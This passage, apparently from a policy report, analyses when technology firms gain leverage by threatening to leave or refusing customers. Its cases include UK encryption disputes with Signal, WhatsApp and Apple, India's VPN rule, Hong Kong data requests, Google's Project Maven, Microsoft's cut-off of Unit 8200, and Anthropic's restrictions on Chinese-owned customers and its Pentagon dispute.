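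The paper similarly finds that if most investors are even slightly socially responsible, voice produces the best outcome for society, whereas exit does so only if everyone cares a good deal about society. If most investors are selfish, they outvote the rest, so exit does more good than voice, though neither usually produces the best outcome. An earlier version, *Exit vs. Voice* (2020), found that exit can leave society worse off than if everyone were selfish, because people's reasons for joining a boycott don't match what would be best overall.

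The case for voice depends on a vote that binds the company, but managers have a lot of control over what shareholders vote on, and many American shareholder resolutions on social questions are only advisory. People also don't act purely for results. In the survey on Russia, many respondents would have broken with a company even after learning that this would not affect it. Real boycotts may therefore be bigger than the model predicts, though other buyers would still undo part of their effect.

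### When the target is a government

A technology company has no vote in the parliament that regulates it. It can lobby, publish letters and sue, but a government can ignore the first two. Leaving the country also puts less direct pressure on a government than a customer boycott puts on a company, because a boycott cuts the company's profits. A messaging app that leaves mainly hurts its users there, and the government suffers only if they blame it.

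Suppose that a demand is worth V to the government if the company complies, that the company's departure would cost the government L, and that the government puts the chance of departure at p. Pressing the demand is then worth (1 − p)V − pL, so the government should give way when

p > V ÷ (V + L)

If a government would lose four times as much from the company's departure as it would gain from the demand, a 20% chance of departure is enough to make it yield. If the loss and gain are equal, the chance has to exceed 50%, and if the loss is only a tenth of the gain, it has to exceed 91%. A government that would be pleased to see the company go will not yield to a threat to leave.

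L rises with the number of users who would blame the government and falls when users can easily switch to an alternative. The company's home government can raise L by putting trade or intelligence ties at stake. The value of p depends largely on how much compliance would harm the company elsewhere. A company that would have to weaken its product worldwide to stay in one country has a good reason to leave.

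A government can also respond to a threat to leave by keeping the power in law but not using it. This avoids the losses from a withdrawal for the time being and leaves the government free to try again.

### Signal and WhatsApp against the Online Safety Bill

In 2023 the British Parliament was debating the Online Safety Bill, which would let the regulator, Ofcom, order a service to use approved technology to find child sexual abuse material, even in private messages. Signal and WhatsApp use end-to-end encryption, so only the sender and the recipient can read a message. For such services, campaigners usually propose client-side scanning, in which software checks messages on the user's phone before they are encrypted. Security researchers object that this defeats the purpose of the encryption.

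In February 2023, Signal's president, Meredith Whittaker, said Signal would "absolutely 100% walk" rather than undermine its users' trust, according to IAPP's *Messaging app will leave UK if law weakens end-to-end encryption* (2023). The Home Office replied that the Online Safety Bill did not ban encryption. WhatsApp's head, Will Cathcart, took a similar position to Whittaker's, and in April they joined the heads of other messaging apps in an open letter opposing the bill, as IAPP's *Encrypted chat app executives pen letter opposing UK Online Safety Bill* (2023) reported. Cathcart had pointed out that about 98% of WhatsApp's users lived outside Britain. That made the threat easy to believe, because scanning messages would have damaged the product for all of them. According to Open Rights Group's *Online Safety Bill*, 40 million people in Britain use messaging apps, and any of them might have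 blamed ministers for losing one.

The concession came on 6 September, at the bill's third reading in the House of Lords (Parallel Parliament, 2023). The minister, Lord Parkinson, said that Ofcom could not require technology that did not exist. Lord Moylan, a fellow Conservative, objected that the clause contained no such limit. Parkinson answered that the clause required minimum standards of accuracy, and that Ofcom could not use the power if no technology met them. Whittaker called the government's position "a victory, not a defeat", according to IAPP's *UK will not immediately enforce disputed Online Safety Act provision* (2023), while ministers insisted that they had not changed the bill.

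The ministers were nearly right about the bill's text. Computer Weekly's *Government boosts protection for encryption in Online Safety Bill* reported that the government added a requirement for independent expert advice, but that two amendments offering encrypted services stronger protection failed. The companies won a promise about how the regulator would use the power, but the power still became law as section 121 of the Act.

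The threats' influence on the promise is uncertain. They came before it, but Parkinson did not cite them, and dozens of academic security researchers had told the government that no suitable technology existed, so it could have made the same promise on technical grounds alone. Still, researchers had made the technical case for years, and ministers offered public reassurance only after the operators of two well-known apps had said they would leave.

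Signal and WhatsApp still operate in Britain without scanning. On 16 November 2026 Ofcom left client-side scanning out of its new child safety rules because it had no power to regulate devices, according to Martin (2026), *UK leaves client-side scanning out of new child safety rules*. It did not rule out using section 121, but it cannot issue an order until a tool has been accredited against official accuracy standards. The government published those standards in September, in *Minimum standards of accuracy in the detection of terrorism and CSEA content* (2026), and Ofcom has not announced any accredited tool. The lack of suitable technology reassured the companies in 2023, but accreditation is now the only step missing, and they may have to repeat their threat to leave.

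### Apple's withdrawal of its strongest encryption

Apple threatened to leave too, but fared worse. In July 2023, in response to plans to extend the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, it said it would remove iMessage and FaceTime from Britain rather than weaken their security. Parliament passed the changes in April 2024. The Act already allowed the home secretary to give a company a technical capability notice, a secret order to maintain the ability to help with investigations. In early 2025 the press reported that Apple had received one.

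In February 2025 Apple stopped offering new users in Britain Advanced Data Protection, an optional setting that keeps the encryption keys for most iCloud data on the user's own devices. It did not remove iMessage or FaceTime. Apple says the change leaves these users without end-to-end encryption for backups, photos, notes and seven other kinds of data. Fifteen more kinds, such as passwords and health records, are still end-to-end encrypted by default. The change also weakens protection for stored iMessages, because a backup can contain a copy of the key to them.

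A withdrawal like this puts very little pressure on the Home Office. For users without the setting, Apple holds the keys and can hand over the data under a warrant, which is what the government wanted. *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice* (Martin, 2026) concludes that Apple appears to have "effectively complied" by withdrawing the feature. In the formula, L was close to zero or even negative. Few voters would have missed an optional setting that many had probably never heard of, whereas losing iMessage would have annoyed almost every iPhone owner in the UK.

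But the withdrawal did not satisfy the first notice. Computer Weekly's *Court dismisses Apple’s appeal against Home Office backdoor* reports that the notice required Apple to give access, under a warrant, to both ordinary iCloud data and data covered by Advanced Data Protection. American officials objected that this would expose Americans' data. President Trump compared the demand to Chinese practice, and Tulsi Gabbard, then Director of National Intelligence, ordered a legal review.

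Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson (2026), the three judges who heard the case at the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, describe what followed in their judgment. In July 2025 a British official told the *Financial Times* that the Home Office was "basically going to have to back down". On 19 August Gabbard announced that Britain had agreed to drop its demand for access to Americans' data. On 1 October the newspaper reported that the Home Office had issued a new order in September, and that Washington was no longer pressing the Home Office to back down. The new order covers only British users, according to *Apple fights the UK's narrowed iCloud backdoor order* (Constantin, 2026).

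British officials themselves named American pressure as the reason for retreating, which is unusually good evidence of cause. The case also shows the limits of a home government's help, since Washington defended American users but lost interest in British ones once the order no longer covered Americans. Apple's refusal to build the access also mattered, because it kept the dispute going until Washington stepped in.

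The tribunal dismissed Apple's first case in October 2025 because circumstances had changed, and Apple brought a second in July 2026. WhatsApp had tried and failed to join the first case, according to Computer Weekly's *WhatsApp is refused right to intervene in Apple legal action*. On 19 November 2026 the judges confirmed that the government had given Apple a notice, something ministers had refused to admit for almost two years. They did not publish its contents or decide whether it was lawful. The main hearing should take place in the first half of 2027.

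British customers who turned the setting on before February 2025 still have it, according to *Two-Tier Encryption in the UK* (MacAnorak, 2026). Apple says they will have to turn it off to keep using iCloud, but had set no deadline by late November, according to *UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice* (2026).

### VPN companies and India's record-keeping rule

A virtual private network (VPN) sends a user's internet traffic through the provider's servers, hiding the user's location from websites and the traffic from the local internet company. In April 2022 India's Computer Emergency Response Team ordered VPN providers to keep customers' names, contact details and internet addresses for at least five years. The digital rights group EFF (2022) objected that the government had consulted nobody. It reported that the minister responsible, Rajeev Chandrasekhar, had defended the lack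 of consultation by claiming that the order had no effect on citizens.

The Indian minister Chandrasekhar told companies that disliked the country's cybersecurity rule to "pull out of India", according to The Record's *ExpressVPN pulls servers out of India over cybersecurity law* (2022). Because he had already suggested leaving, threatening to do so gave companies little leverage. ExpressVPN (2022) announced on 2 June that it was removing its Indian servers, and NordVPN, Surfshark and Proton did the same within a few months. The government gave providers until 25 September to comply but did not change the rule.

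The companies gave up very little. ExpressVPN's customers could still get an Indian internet address, supplied from machines in Singapore and Britain (The Hacker News, 2022), and customers in India could still subscribe. The providers achieved their main aim of not keeping the records, though connections were slightly slower. The government maintained that the rule applied to any company serving Indian users, wherever its servers stood, but it had few ways of enforcing this against companies with no staff or equipment in the country.

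The Indian government also applied pressure through app stores. In January 2025, Apple and Google removed several VPN apps from their Indian stores on its orders. The largest VPN brands were not among them, but the removals showed that a VPN company beyond the reach of Indian law still depends on Apple and Google, which are subject to it. By late 2026, there was no sign of a repeal of the 2022 rule.

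WhatsApp was in a much stronger position in India. A 2021 rule requires large messaging services to trace a message to its first sender, which WhatsApp argues it cannot do without breaking its encryption. In April 2024 its lawyer told the Delhi High Court that WhatsApp would leave India if forced to break it. WhatsApp had about 500 million users there, and many small businesses and public bodies relied on it. A year later the case was still undecided and WhatsApp had kept its encryption. The Indian government has not said that the threat influenced it, but it has treated WhatsApp far more gently than it treated the VPN companies.

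### Data requests from the Hong Kong police

Beijing imposed a national security law on Hong Kong on 30 June 2020. Article 43 and the rules issued under it let police search premises without a warrant, intercept communications and order platforms to remove content (Global Voices, *Tech giants halt data requests*, 2020). Within a week Facebook, WhatsApp, Google, Twitter, Signal, Zoom, Microsoft and Telegram had stopped answering the Hong Kong government's requests for user data, while Apple was still assessing the law (McGregor, *How Hong Kong’s new security law is already throttling its open Internet*, 2020). Only TikTok, whose parent company is Chinese, left the city altogether.

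The other companies stayed in Hong Kong and refused only some government requests. Google continued to review requests to remove content, according to Focus Malaysia's *Tech companies suspend processing HK govt data requests*. American law already barred American companies from giving the contents of messages directly to most foreign police forces, so the pause on data requests mostly withheld account details and login records. In August Google became the first company reported to have made the pause permanent, and told the authorities to apply through the US Justice Department (Hong Kong Free Press, 2020). It later disclosed that it had answered three of 43 requests in the second half of 2020, two about human trafficking and one about a threat to life.

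Neither Beijing nor the Hong Kong government softened the law. The police could still get records from local telephone companies and search the phones they seized.

A year later, in June 2021, an industry group whose members included Google, Facebook and Twitter warned that they might stop offering services in Hong Kong if a new law against doxxing (publishing people's private details) made local staff liable for users' posts. The legislature passed the law that autumn, and the companies stayed. Hong Kong's officials could reasonably conclude that the companies would tolerate a lot before leaving. When an appeal court banned the protest song "Glory to Hong Kong" in May 2024, YouTube blocked 32 videos of it for viewers in the city. By late 2026 neither the authorities nor Google had announced any change to the arrangement on data requests.

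### What made a threat work

| Dispute | Who would have missed the service | Substitutes | Companies acting together | Home government | Result by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Messaging apps, UK, 2023 | Up to 40 million users | Other apps under the same law | Yes, by open letter | Little public part | Power kept but unused |
| Apple's iCloud setting, UK, 2025 | Users of one optional setting | Encrypted storage from smaller firms | No | Strong pressure | Order narrowed to British users |
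| VPN servers, India, 2022 | Hardly anyone | The same firms' servers abroad | Yes, over some months | Little public part | Rule kept |
| Police data requests, Hong Kong, 2020 | The police, slightly | Telephone companies, seized phones | Yes, within a week | Strong support | Law kept |

An industry-wide refusal leaves users with no substitute to switch to, but this only helps if the government minds losing the service. Eight large companies acted together in Hong Kong and won no concessions. Acting together probably did help in Britain, where WhatsApp users would have had less reason to blame ministers if they could have switched to Signal.

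Having many users gave companies leverage in countries where those users vote. Hong Kong's 7.5 million residents used Google and Facebook heavily, but their opinion had little influence on the government, and Beijing blocks both services on the mainland. India has competitive elections, but the VPN companies had no leverage there because so few voters depended on servers inside the country. WhatsApp's treatment in India supports this reading, although slow courts may explain part of it.

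US pressure changed British policy within months but had no visible effect on Hong Kong's. Britain relies on American intelligence and trade, and its officials wanted the dispute to end. China treated American criticism of the security law as interference, and US sanctions on 11 Hong Kong officials in August 2020 led to no concession on the law. A home government can help a company only where the host government cares about the relationship, which is not the case in most countries that companies leave over human rights.

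These disputes are too few and too different to show which condition matters most. Successful private threats are also missing, since neither side has a reason to publicise them. It seems safe to conclude that the public threats with the best results came from companies whose departure would have inconvenienced millions of voters, and that even these won a delay, not a repeal.

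## Refusing one government customer: Project Maven and Microsoft's cloud in Israel

WhatsApp's threat to leave Britain carried some weight because millions of voters would have missed the app. A firm that refuses a single government agency has less to bargain with because it cuts off no other users. It keeps its offices in the country and usually goes on selling to other parts of the same government, so the refusal costs it little and is easy to undo. The agency can give the work to a rival at the next contract, and the firm can bid again if its managers change their minds. Both happened after Google gave up a Pentagon drone project in 2018.

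### What Google did for Project Maven

The Pentagon set up Project Maven in 2017 because American drones were recording far more video than analysts could watch. The software used computer vision, trained on images labelled by people, to mark objects in the footage. The first version looked for 38 kinds of object, such as vehicles and people, and an analyst then checked the marks. Google agreed in September 2017 to supply AI tools for the project, according to Fortune's *Google Won't Continue Its A.I. Drone Deal With Pentagon After Staff Protests* (2018). The company said its tools only flagged images for human review and were for non-offensive uses. Critics replied that identifying targets is part of carrying out strikes.

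Google worked through a Virginia contractor, ECS Federal, an arrangement The Intercept (2018) described as a way of concealing the deal. Executives played it down as a $9 million contract, though the company expected the work to grow to $250 million a year.

The contract became public in March 2018. *Google Renounces AI Work on Weapons* (Castelino, 2018) reported that about 4,000 employees signed a letter asking the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel the contract. Several employees resigned. On 1 June Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, told staff that the company would let the contract lapse in March 2019.

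The protest against Maven is an unusually clear cause of Google's withdrawal. The Intercept (2019) reported that Google had won the contract against other technology giants, and the company wanted more such work. The only thing that had changed by June was the protest, and Gizmodo reported that Greene told staff the backlash had been terrible for the company.

A week later Pichai published Google's AI Principles, which listed applications the company would not pursue, including weapons and any surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms. Google said it would keep working with the military in other areas, such as cybersecurity, training, and search and rescue. That October it stayed out of the bidding for JEDI, a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, partly because it could not be sure the work would fit the principles and partly because it lacked some of the required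 security certifications.

### Who did the work afterwards

Google let the contract run out, which gave the Pentagon nine months to find other suppliers. It also told staff in early 2019 that the company taking over would use Google's ordinary cloud computers for some of the work. *Forbes* reported in 2021 that Amazon and Microsoft had won about $50 million of Maven work since Google's departure. But the main beneficiary was Palantir, an American data-analysis company that stepped in shortly after Google left and has been the project's main industry partner ever since, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* by CSIS, a Washington think tank.

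In May 2024 Palantir won a five-year contract to bring its Maven Smart System to thousands of users at five combatant commands, the headquarters that direct American operations in each part of the world (Albon (2024), in *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools*). A year later the Pentagon raised the ceiling on Palantir's Maven work above $1 billion, or more than $200 million a year over five years. That is close to what Google had expected to earn, so its forecast of the business it was giving up looks about right, although the ceiling is the most the Pentagon may order, and it may have paid less.

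On 9 March 2026 the deputy defence secretary, Steve Feinberg, ordered the Pentagon to make the Maven Smart System a program of record, a permanent programme with its own place in the budget, by the end of September. He promised "stable funding" in the memo, which DefenseScoop (2026) obtained. The Pentagon's budget request for 2027 includes $2.3 billion for the system and a related platform, the Joint Fires Network.

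Besides labelling drone video, Palantir's system gathers satellite images, radar and intercepted signals on one map, proposes aircraft or weapons for each target, and lets the user order the strike from the same screen. Harper (2026) reported in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* that the number of users rose from about 50,000 in January 2026 to more than 100,000 in September because of the American war with Iran. The Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, credited the system with helping American forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about one every four minutes. Terrill (2026) reported in *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* that the Marine Corps opened the system to all its commands in October.

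The replacement rate was therefore 1, or higher counting the project's growth. Google's exit may have delayed Maven by some months in 2019, but any effect on its present size is hard to see. The exit did change who worked on the project. Google's engineers had objected loudly and forced their managers to respond, whereas Palantir had always sought military work and recruited people who wanted to do it.

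### Google's way back

In December 2022, while its weapons pledge was still in force, Google returned to defence work by winning a share of a $9 billion Pentagon cloud contract, alongside Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle. The pledge did not rule this out, because storage and computing for an army are not weapons in themselves.

On 4 February 2025 Google deleted its list of AI applications it would not pursue, as Bloomberg's *Google Removes Language on Weapons From Public AI Principles* (2025) reported. Google justified this by saying that democracies should lead in AI development. In the new text, it promised "appropriate human oversight" and due diligence. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Google Joins Other Tech Giants In Retreating From Human Rights Commitments* (2025) called the remaining language on human rights "almost meaningless". The pledge had lasted six years and eight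 months, about as long as Axon's refusal to put face recognition in body cameras.

In July 2025 Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI each received a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million. Biddle (2026) obtained the paperwork through a lawsuit and reports in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* that the companies agreed to build prototypes for purposes ranging from logistics to "warfighting". Google's Gemini then became the first model on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's general AI portal. The portal grew from 80,000 users at its launch in December 2025 to 1.5 million daily users by June, according to *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million* (Constantin, 2026).

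In late April 2026, Google extended its contract to classified networks. The terms, described in Reuters' *Google signs classified AI deal with Pentagon, The Information reports* (2026), differ considerably from Google's 2018 promises.

| | AI Principles, 2018 | Classified contract, 2026, as reported |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons | No AI for weapons whose main purpose is to injure people | AI "should not be used for" autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight |
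| Surveillance | None that violates internationally accepted norms | AI "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance |
| Other uses | Google decides | "Any lawful government purpose" |
| Safety filters | Google sets them | Google helps to adjust them at the government's request |
| Who has the last word | Google | The government, since Google has no veto over lawful operations |

"Should not" is weaker than "must not", and the clause on surveillance covers only Americans at home. The contract would allow Google's models to help choose targets under human supervision, which is roughly what the 2018 protesters feared Maven would become. Google told Reuters it remained committed to the consensus against domestic mass surveillance and against autonomous weapons without human control.

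### Why staff won in 2018 and lost in 2026

Google's staff also tried to stop the classified deal. On 27 April, more than 600 of them, including over 20 directors and vice presidents, published a letter asking Pichai to refuse it (AFP, *600 Google staff urge CEO to reject classified military AI contract*, 2026). Google signed at four o'clock that afternoon, according to Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026).

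The protest was smaller this time. About one in 20 of the 85,000 employees of Google's parent company, Alphabet, signed in 2018, compared with about one in 300 of some 190,000 in 2026. Employees also had more reason to be cautious, because Google had fired about 50 people in 2024 after sit-ins over its work for the Israeli government.

Google's management had more to lose by giving way to staff in 2026 than it did over Maven, a $9 million contract it could drop without upsetting the rest of its business. The Pentagon had become a large customer, OpenAI and xAI had already accepted similar terms, and the government had just declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk for rejecting them. Staff pressure probably works best on a small contract, before the firm has built a business around the customer.

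Since then, opponents have mostly protested by leaving. A Google director resigned in June over the Pentagon contracts, the research engineer Sofia Liguori left DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, in October, and other staff have also left. One of them, Alex Turner, writes in *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, his account of trying to stop the deal from inside, that senior managers had insisted Google would not cave in. With each resignation Google loses a skilled employee, but it also loses someone who would have argued against the next contract, which is Hirschman's point about exit weakening voice.

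DeepMind's British staff are trying to change Google's policy from within. In May they asked Google to recognise two unions for about 1,000 people in London. They want Google to restore its weapons pledge and stop the American and Israeli militaries from using its AI. Morningstar's *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks* reported that Google declined to recognise the unions but offered to meet through Acas, the British conciliation service. A recognised union, unlike a petition, could press the company year after year. But British law on recognition covers pay, hours and holidays, and would not oblige Google to bargain over its customers.

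Google kept using the ethics review process it built after Maven, even after dropping the pledge that the process was meant to enforce. In February 2026 it withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon contest to build voice control for drone swarms, although it had been among the successful entrants. Bloomberg's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026) cited records showing that the decision followed an internal ethics review. Google officially attributed it to a lack of resources. Because Google left quietly and gave a different reason, its example could hardly have influenced anyone. BGR's *Google Stopped Its Campaign To Build America's Next-Gen Drone Swarms* noted that xAI, Palantir and OpenAI had also got through the first round.

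### Microsoft and the phone recordings of Unit 8200

Unit 8200 is the Israeli military's signals intelligence unit. On 6 August 2025 *The Guardian*, working with the Israeli outlets *+972 Magazine* and *Local Call*, reported that the unit was storing recordings of huge numbers of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. Sources in the unit said officers had used the calls to help choose targets for air strikes in Gaza.

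Staff concerns and press reports had already prompted Microsoft to review its Israeli business once, Fortune reported, and in May 2025 the company announced that it had found no evidence that anyone had used its technology to harm people in Gaza. The *Guardian* article led to a second review by the American law firm Covington & Burling.

Microsoft promises customers not to open their files, so the company and its lawyers reviewed Microsoft's own invoices, emails and internal documents. These supported parts of the newspaper's report, including the unit's use of storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. On 25 September Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told staff that the company had disabled those subscriptions because it does not supply technology for mass surveillance of civilians (Smith, in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*). He thanked the newspaper, whose sources had information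 that Microsoft could not see. A cloud company that does not look at its customers' data has to rely on others to find breaches of its rules.

Microsoft could switch off its cloud services remotely, but it did so fifty days after the *Guardian*'s first article. According to the newspaper's follow-up report, reproduced by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, Unit 8200 seems to have moved the recordings out of the Netherlands within days of that article. The newspaper put the archive at up to 8,000 terabytes, which a very fast connection of 100 gigabits a second could copy in about a week.

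Intelligence sources told the newspaper that Unit 8200 planned to move the data to Amazon's cloud. Neither Amazon nor the Israeli military commented, and neither has since confirmed where the recordings are. An Israeli security official said at the time that the cut-off would not harm the military's operations. The unit lost the AI tools it had been using on Azure and had to rebuild its system elsewhere in a hurry, but there is no evidence that it stopped recording calls.

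If the archive did go to Amazon, it went to a supplier with less freedom to cut off Israel's service. Amazon and Google have supplied cloud services to the Israeli government since 2021 under a $1.2 billion contract called Project Nimbus. In October 2025 *The Guardian* and its partners reported that the contract forbids the two companies from suspending Israel's access, even if Israel breaks their terms of service. Microsoft had bid for Nimbus and lost, reportedly in part because it rejected some of Israel's conditions. Google says that Nimbus is not aimed at classified or military work involving weapons or intelligence. Neither Google nor Amazon has ended the contract.

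Microsoft closed its inquiry in June 2026. Its *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up* announced closer checks before national-security deals, a review of how the company manages employees who hold foreign security clearances, and an anonymous channel for staff to report misuse. The clearances matter because an employee sworn to secrecy by a foreign government may be unable to tell head office what the customer is doing. The Decoder pointed out that the summary does not mention that staff left Microsoft's Israeli subsidiary. Microsoft still sells software, cloud services and AI, including translation, to the Israeli defence ministry.

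Microsoft still faces complaints over its remaining Israeli business. On 7 December, *Microsoft faces Dutch privacy complaint over alleged Israeli surveillance of Palestinians* (i24NEWS, 2026) reported that two advocacy groups had filed a privacy complaint against the company in the Netherlands over a different set of data, from an Israeli government app that Palestinians use.

Microsoft's employees had been protesting for more than a year, and in August 2025 some of them occupied Smith's office. Microsoft fired several protesters. IHRB's *Business responsibility in the Israeli-Palestine conflict* credits outside journalism and the legal review, not the staff, for the decision. That seems right about the trigger, since an earlier review prompted by employee pressure had found nothing, and the second succeeded because reporters had sources inside Unit 8200. The protests may still have made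 it harder for Microsoft to ignore the article.

### Rivals and contract terms

No large competitor followed Google in 2018. Amazon and Microsoft took Maven work, and that October Smith wrote that Microsoft would go on supplying the American military. Jeff Bezos of Amazon said the country would be in trouble if big technology companies turned their backs on the Pentagon. Google eventually followed its rivals: OpenAI dropped its ban on military uses in January 2024, Meta opened its models to American defence agencies that November, and Google deleted its pledge a few months later. On 1 May 2026 the Pentagon named Google among eight companies with agreements for AI on classified networks, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026).

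The 2018 protest may have influenced the Pentagon. Its advisers began drafting ethical principles for military AI that year, and the department adopted them in February 2020. They require people to stay responsible for AI systems and to be able to switch off any that behave in unintended ways. The Pentagon had regulated autonomous weapons since 2012, so it might have written the principles anyway, but the dispute with Google gave officials a reason to reassure engineers.

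No other cloud company has publicly followed Microsoft's example either. Microsoft could act against Unit 8200 because it had sold to the Israeli defence ministry on standard commercial terms, which prohibit mass surveillance and apply to every customer. The Nimbus contract reportedly rules out that kind of action, and Google's classified contract with the Pentagon gives the company no veto. Governments that buy AI seem to have understood that a supplier can use its terms of service against them, and they are negotiating those terms out of their contracts before they sign.

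### Whether to serve the military at all

Supporters of military work argue that an elected government should decide how to defend a country, under laws that courts and legislators can enforce, and that a company's engineers have no mandate to overrule it. They add that the country's enemies will use AI whatever American firms do.

Critics of withdrawal also argue that better software can make war more careful. Maven's founding director, Drew Cukor, told an interviewer in March 2026 that analysts used to spend 97% of their time collecting data and 3% analysing it. Analysts with more time to think should make fewer mistakes. Maven also supports the argument that others will replace a company that withdraws, because the Pentagon built the system without Google, and Google lost any say in how it developed.

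Opponents doubt that faster targeting is more careful. CSIS cites an assessment of exercises in 2023 and 2024, in which about 20 soldiers using Maven matched a targeting unit of more than 2,000 people from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. CSIS takes this as a gain in productivity with no loss of judgement, but the comparison does not show how often either group picked the wrong target. At one target every four minutes, the human check on each may become a formality.

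The democratic argument also does little for the people the technology is used against. Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank cannot vote in Israeli elections, and Iranians have no say in US policy. The law may not protect them much either, since "any lawful government purpose" covers whatever the government's own lawyers approve, often in secret.

Google's staff made a more practical objection in their April letter. Google cannot see what its models do on the Pentagon's classified networks, because those networks are cut off from the internet. The Next Web's *Google's AI researchers told management to refuse classified military work* summed up the remaining safeguard as "trust us". Microsoft, by contrast, could read its own invoices and disable an account. A firm that can do neither has very little influence after it signs a contract, so the argument that it can do more good by staying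 involved depends on the terms it secures beforehand.

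## AI developers that refused customers: Chinese-owned firms and the Pentagon

Anthropic tried to keep two such terms in its Pentagon contract in early 2026, and the Trump administration responded by trying to shut it out of all federal business. Five months earlier, the company had turned away Chinese-owned customers, and the U.S. government had not objected. The same firm made both decisions within half a year, so much of the difference in results comes from who the customers were.

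### OpenAI blocks traffic from China

OpenAI has never officially sold access to its models in China, but developers there used them by sending requests through other countries to its API, the interface that lets other companies' software use a model. In late June 2024 OpenAI emailed these developers that it would block their traffic from 9 July, saying only that it was taking further steps against traffic from places it did not support. A few weeks earlier it had reported that propagandists in China and elsewhere were using its models, and the US government was drafting limits on American investment in Chinese AI. Either could have prompted the decision. OpenAI did not disclose the revenue it gave up. This is a weak example of a principled withdrawal because OpenAI was enforcing an old rule and gave no ethical reason.

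Chinese rivals made offers to the stranded developers within days. Zhipu AI, a Beijing start-up, promised 150 million free tokens, the word fragments by which AI companies measure and charge for a model's work. Alibaba's cloud division offered 22 million, and Baidu, which had taken over most of Google's search users, offered 50 million and free help with switching. Microsoft, OpenAI's partner, said that its cloud customers in China could still use OpenAI's models on servers outside the country, so business customers could keep the same models by using Microsoft's service.

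### Anthropic's rule on Chinese ownership

Anthropic did not sell in China, but a Chinese company could buy Claude through a subsidiary in, say, Singapore. Although no American law required it to, Anthropic closed this route in early September 2025 by refusing to sell to any company more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies based in places where Anthropic does not sell.

Anthropic gave two reasons. First, Chinese law can oblige a firm to hand over data or help the intelligence services, so Claude might end up serving the Chinese military. Second, Chinese AI developers could train their own models on Claude's answers, a technique called distillation. Preventing distillation protects Anthropic's business as well as American security, so the company's motives were mixed.

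An Anthropic executive told the *Financial Times* that the rule would cost the company low hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue. Its annualised revenue had passed $5 billion the month before, so a loss of $200 million would be about 4%, compared with the 1% to 2% that analysts thought Google had at stake in China in 2010.

Zhipu again had an offer ready, this time 20 million free tokens and a coding subscription at a seventh of Claude's price. Customers could switch by changing little more than a web address and a password, because DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, two other Chinese developers, had already made their services accept requests written for Claude. For ordinary business use, the replacement rate was probably close to 1 within weeks, and the Chinese developers gained paying customers.

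The rule did have some effect on firms with a reputation to protect. In November 2025 Trae, a coding tool from TikTok's parent company ByteDance, stopped offering Claude to its users outside China. Less scrupulous customers got around the rule. In February 2026 Anthropic reported that DeepSeek, Moonshot and a third Chinese developer, MiniMax, had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, which they used to train their own models. MiniMax accounted for about 13 million of the exchanges. Resellers supplied much of the access. One ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once, and such networks replace accounts as fast as Anthropic closes them.

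Anthropic used these findings to argue for tighter controls on chip exports, so it had a reason to stress their scale, but admitting that thousands of fake customers got through was also embarrassing. All three developers are based in China, so the older location rule already barred them. The ownership rule is probably at least as easy to evade, since it depends on what customers disclose about themselves. The best argument for it is that it makes access slower, more expensive and less reliable for the users Anthropic worries about most, though nobody outside the company has measured whether it does.

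No other large American developer announced an ownership test in the months that followed. OpenAI and Google continued to restrict access by country, and Microsoft went on selling OpenAI's models to Chinese businesses. OpenAI made the same complaint about copying to a congressional committee in February 2026 but did not adopt an ownership test. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to Chinese firms that rent advanced chips over the internet. The bill does not cover models, and the House had passed an earlier version in 2024, before Anthropic's rule.

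### The two uses Anthropic would not allow

American defence and intelligence agencies had been using Claude since 2024, and Anthropic was one of four developers that won Pentagon contracts in July 2025. The fullest account of what followed is Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). Anthropic had already loosened its ordinary terms for military users, letting them use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations. It still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

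These limits were narrow. They did not protect foreigners from surveillance. Anthropic objected to autonomous weapons because Claude was not yet reliable enough, so this objection, like Axon's to face recognition, could lapse as the technology improved. Its argument on surveillance, that AI makes possible things existing law does not address, was more lasting. The limits were also purely contractual. Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used Claude and had no technical means of enforcing its terms.

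The dispute began in autumn 2025, when Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI portal. The department asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". On 9 January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered the department to put similar language in all its AI contracts. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, exchanged drafts for three months, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

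On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei and gave him until 5 p.m. on the 27th to accept. Otherwise he would declare Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label Congress designed for suppliers who might sabotage military systems. He also mentioned the opposite option, which was to deem Claude essential and compel Anthropic to supply it under the Defense Production Act. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February.

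The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products and gave agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase them out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and told all military contractors to end all commercial activity with Anthropic, even activity unrelated to defence. The formal decision followed on 3 March. Anthropic received notice of it on 4 March, and the same day Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft, writing, "I think we are very close here."

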